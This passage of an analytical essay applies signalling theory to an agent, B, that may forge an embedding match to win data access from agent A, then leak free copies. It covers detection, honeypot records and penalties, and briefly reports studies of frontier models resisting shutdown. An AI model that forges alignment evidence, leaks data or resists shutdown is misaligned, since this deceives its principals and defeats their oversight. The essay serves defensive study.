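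Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want different things. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their preferences become more alike.

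A standard example uses a number t that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Here, let t be how far B's meaning actually agrees with A's. A wants to grant an amount of access equal to t, and B always wants b more than that. If b is 0.1, B can credibly convey only whether t is above or below 0.3. A then grants 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of the two ranges. When t is 0.3, B would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so B has no reason to misreport which side of 0.3 t is on. If b is 0.25 or more, B's messages convey nothing. The same is true if B wants full access whatever it means by "share".

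In the basic case, a reported embedding is cheap talk, even though it may look like a measurement. Any agent that wants access can send matching vectors as easily as it can write that it agrees with A.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a costly message can be informative. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and a unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education and keep 1.25 after its cost. The others would keep only 0.5 if they did the same, so they take the wage of 1. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

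For a match to work this way, it would have to be harder for a forger to achieve than for an honest agent. With an altered readout it isn't, and it may even be easier. An honest agent from another developer has its own geometry and might need expensive retraining to reach a very high score, whereas a forger can copy a matching geometry. Raising the threshold could therefore exclude more honest agents than forgers.

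*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models the range between these two cases. The sender bears a lying cost that rises with the size of the lie, either because of random audits or because falsifying evidence takes work. When that cost is zero, the model becomes cheap talk, and as it grows without limit, the model approaches the case of verifiable claims, where unravelling can occur. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, the receiver allows for it, and the senders with the most favourable information bunch together at the highest messages. A checker that reads vectors directly from B's running network is in a similar position, since B has to retrain the network to change them. The checker should expect some inflation and treat the highest scores as the least informative. Cryptographic proof makes the source of the vectors verifiable, but B's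 rule can remain as easy to misstate as before.

The computer scientists Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They studied a user who needs a more powerful computer's help with a problem. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the idea to goals in general. For example, a computer that doesn't know a printer's format can try one format after another and check what comes out.

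This works because of sensing, the user's ability to tell whether it is making progress. Sensing is safe if a lack of progress always eventually produces a warning, and viable if the user keeps getting signs of progress with at least one server (the party whose help it needs). Goldreich and colleagues prove that good enough sensing allows a single strategy to succeed with every helpful server, meaning every server with which some user could succeed. The strategy tries possible interpretations in turn, abandoning each one that fails. It can fail more times if the right interpretation is further down the list, and in general no strategy does much better.

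A structural match gets the same score whether or not B gives away copies, so it isn't sensing. But the match could help A decide which interpretations to try first, which would reduce failed attempts when B is honest.

To sense progress towards its real goal, A would have to notice when its data leaks from B. A leaked copy may leave no trace, so A could keep getting positive feedback after it had failed. It could plant unique false records in the data and watch for them elsewhere. Even so, much of the theory allows a limited number of failures in an endless series, and A may not be able to tolerate even one leak. Goldreich and colleagues also show the value of exploration, which means trying a strategy on small cases that don't matter. This supports testing B with harmless data first.

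The condition that the server is helpful matters even more. If B misreads "share" but would obey a promise that mentions free copies, A can eventually find wording that works. But if B looks for a profitable reading of every promise, no wording will work, and even with good sensing, A can only detect that it has failed.

### What a discovered difference proves

Suppose A's tests reveal that B allows free copies. A now knows that their rules differ, but not whether anyone made them differ on purpose. Honest differences in meaning are common even among people. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used people's judgements of similarity and features to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. People were unaware of this variation and tended to assume that others shared their meanings.

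If 20 agents in 100 have an honest mismatch and 2 have forged a match, and the tests are equally likely to expose either, only one exposed difference in eleven comes from a forgery. The direction of the differences can help distinguish the two. If honest mismatches favour B half the time and those hidden by a forged match always do, five independent differences in B's favour would raise the probability of forgery from 9 to 76 percent. But an honest agent trained on its own company's documents might also lean the same way throughout, so the differences may not be independent.

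A dispute about AI models that resist shutdown shows how hard it is to infer motive from behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test environment where others had reported such resistance. The model's reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to finish its task, and the resistance vanished when the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the instruction's clarity mattered, as did its position. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

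A could try the same remedy by restating the promise so that it names free copies. If B keeps giving them away after that, it can hardly blame ambiguity. If B stops, A learns less, because an agent that had faked the match and just been caught would stop too.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why motives are hard to identify. An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions and goals, but an AI system's beliefs and goals are often both uncertain. The most convincing evidence is an action that contradicts what the agent has said it believes, as when B tells A that free copies count as sharing and then hands one out. Even this isn't conclusive, because *AI Deception* (2025) notes that unfamiliar inputs or limited ability can also cause inconsistent performance. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents, tells its classifier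 to assume ordinary error when in doubt, though it expects that explanation to become less plausible for some behaviour as models improve. The developer's records may be better evidence than anything B does, because there are few innocent explanations for a training run that rewards similarity to A's vectors while preserving a different policy.

This uncertainty limits the penalties A can sensibly use. If A imposes the full penalty of 40 for any difference, an honest agent with an accidental 1 percent difference faces the same 18.2 percent risk of being penalized as a forger. An honest agent that knew the odds would decline any deal worth less than 8.9 to it. If A punishes only proven intent, and can prove it for a quarter of the forgers it catches, the average penalty for a caught forger falls to 10 and A needs 60 tests instead of 20.

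Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find a similar conflict when checks sometimes flag honest applicants by mistake. In a simplified version of their model, the best amount of checking is the least that deters faking, because any more only harms honest people. A firm that isn't hurt by false accusations prefers the harshest permitted penalty and few checks, while a planner who counts the harm they do prefers milder penalties and more checks. The planner's approach seems right for A, since tests take few resources even with cryptographic proofs.

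A could also separate correction from punishment. Whenever A found a difference, B would have to fix its rule and pay for any harm, whatever the cause, but A would impose the large penalty only if there was evidence that someone had arranged the match. A could let agents report differences without penalty before they received any data, which would give honest developers a reason to look for them. A developer who knew of a difference and didn't report it would then find it much harder to call it an accident.
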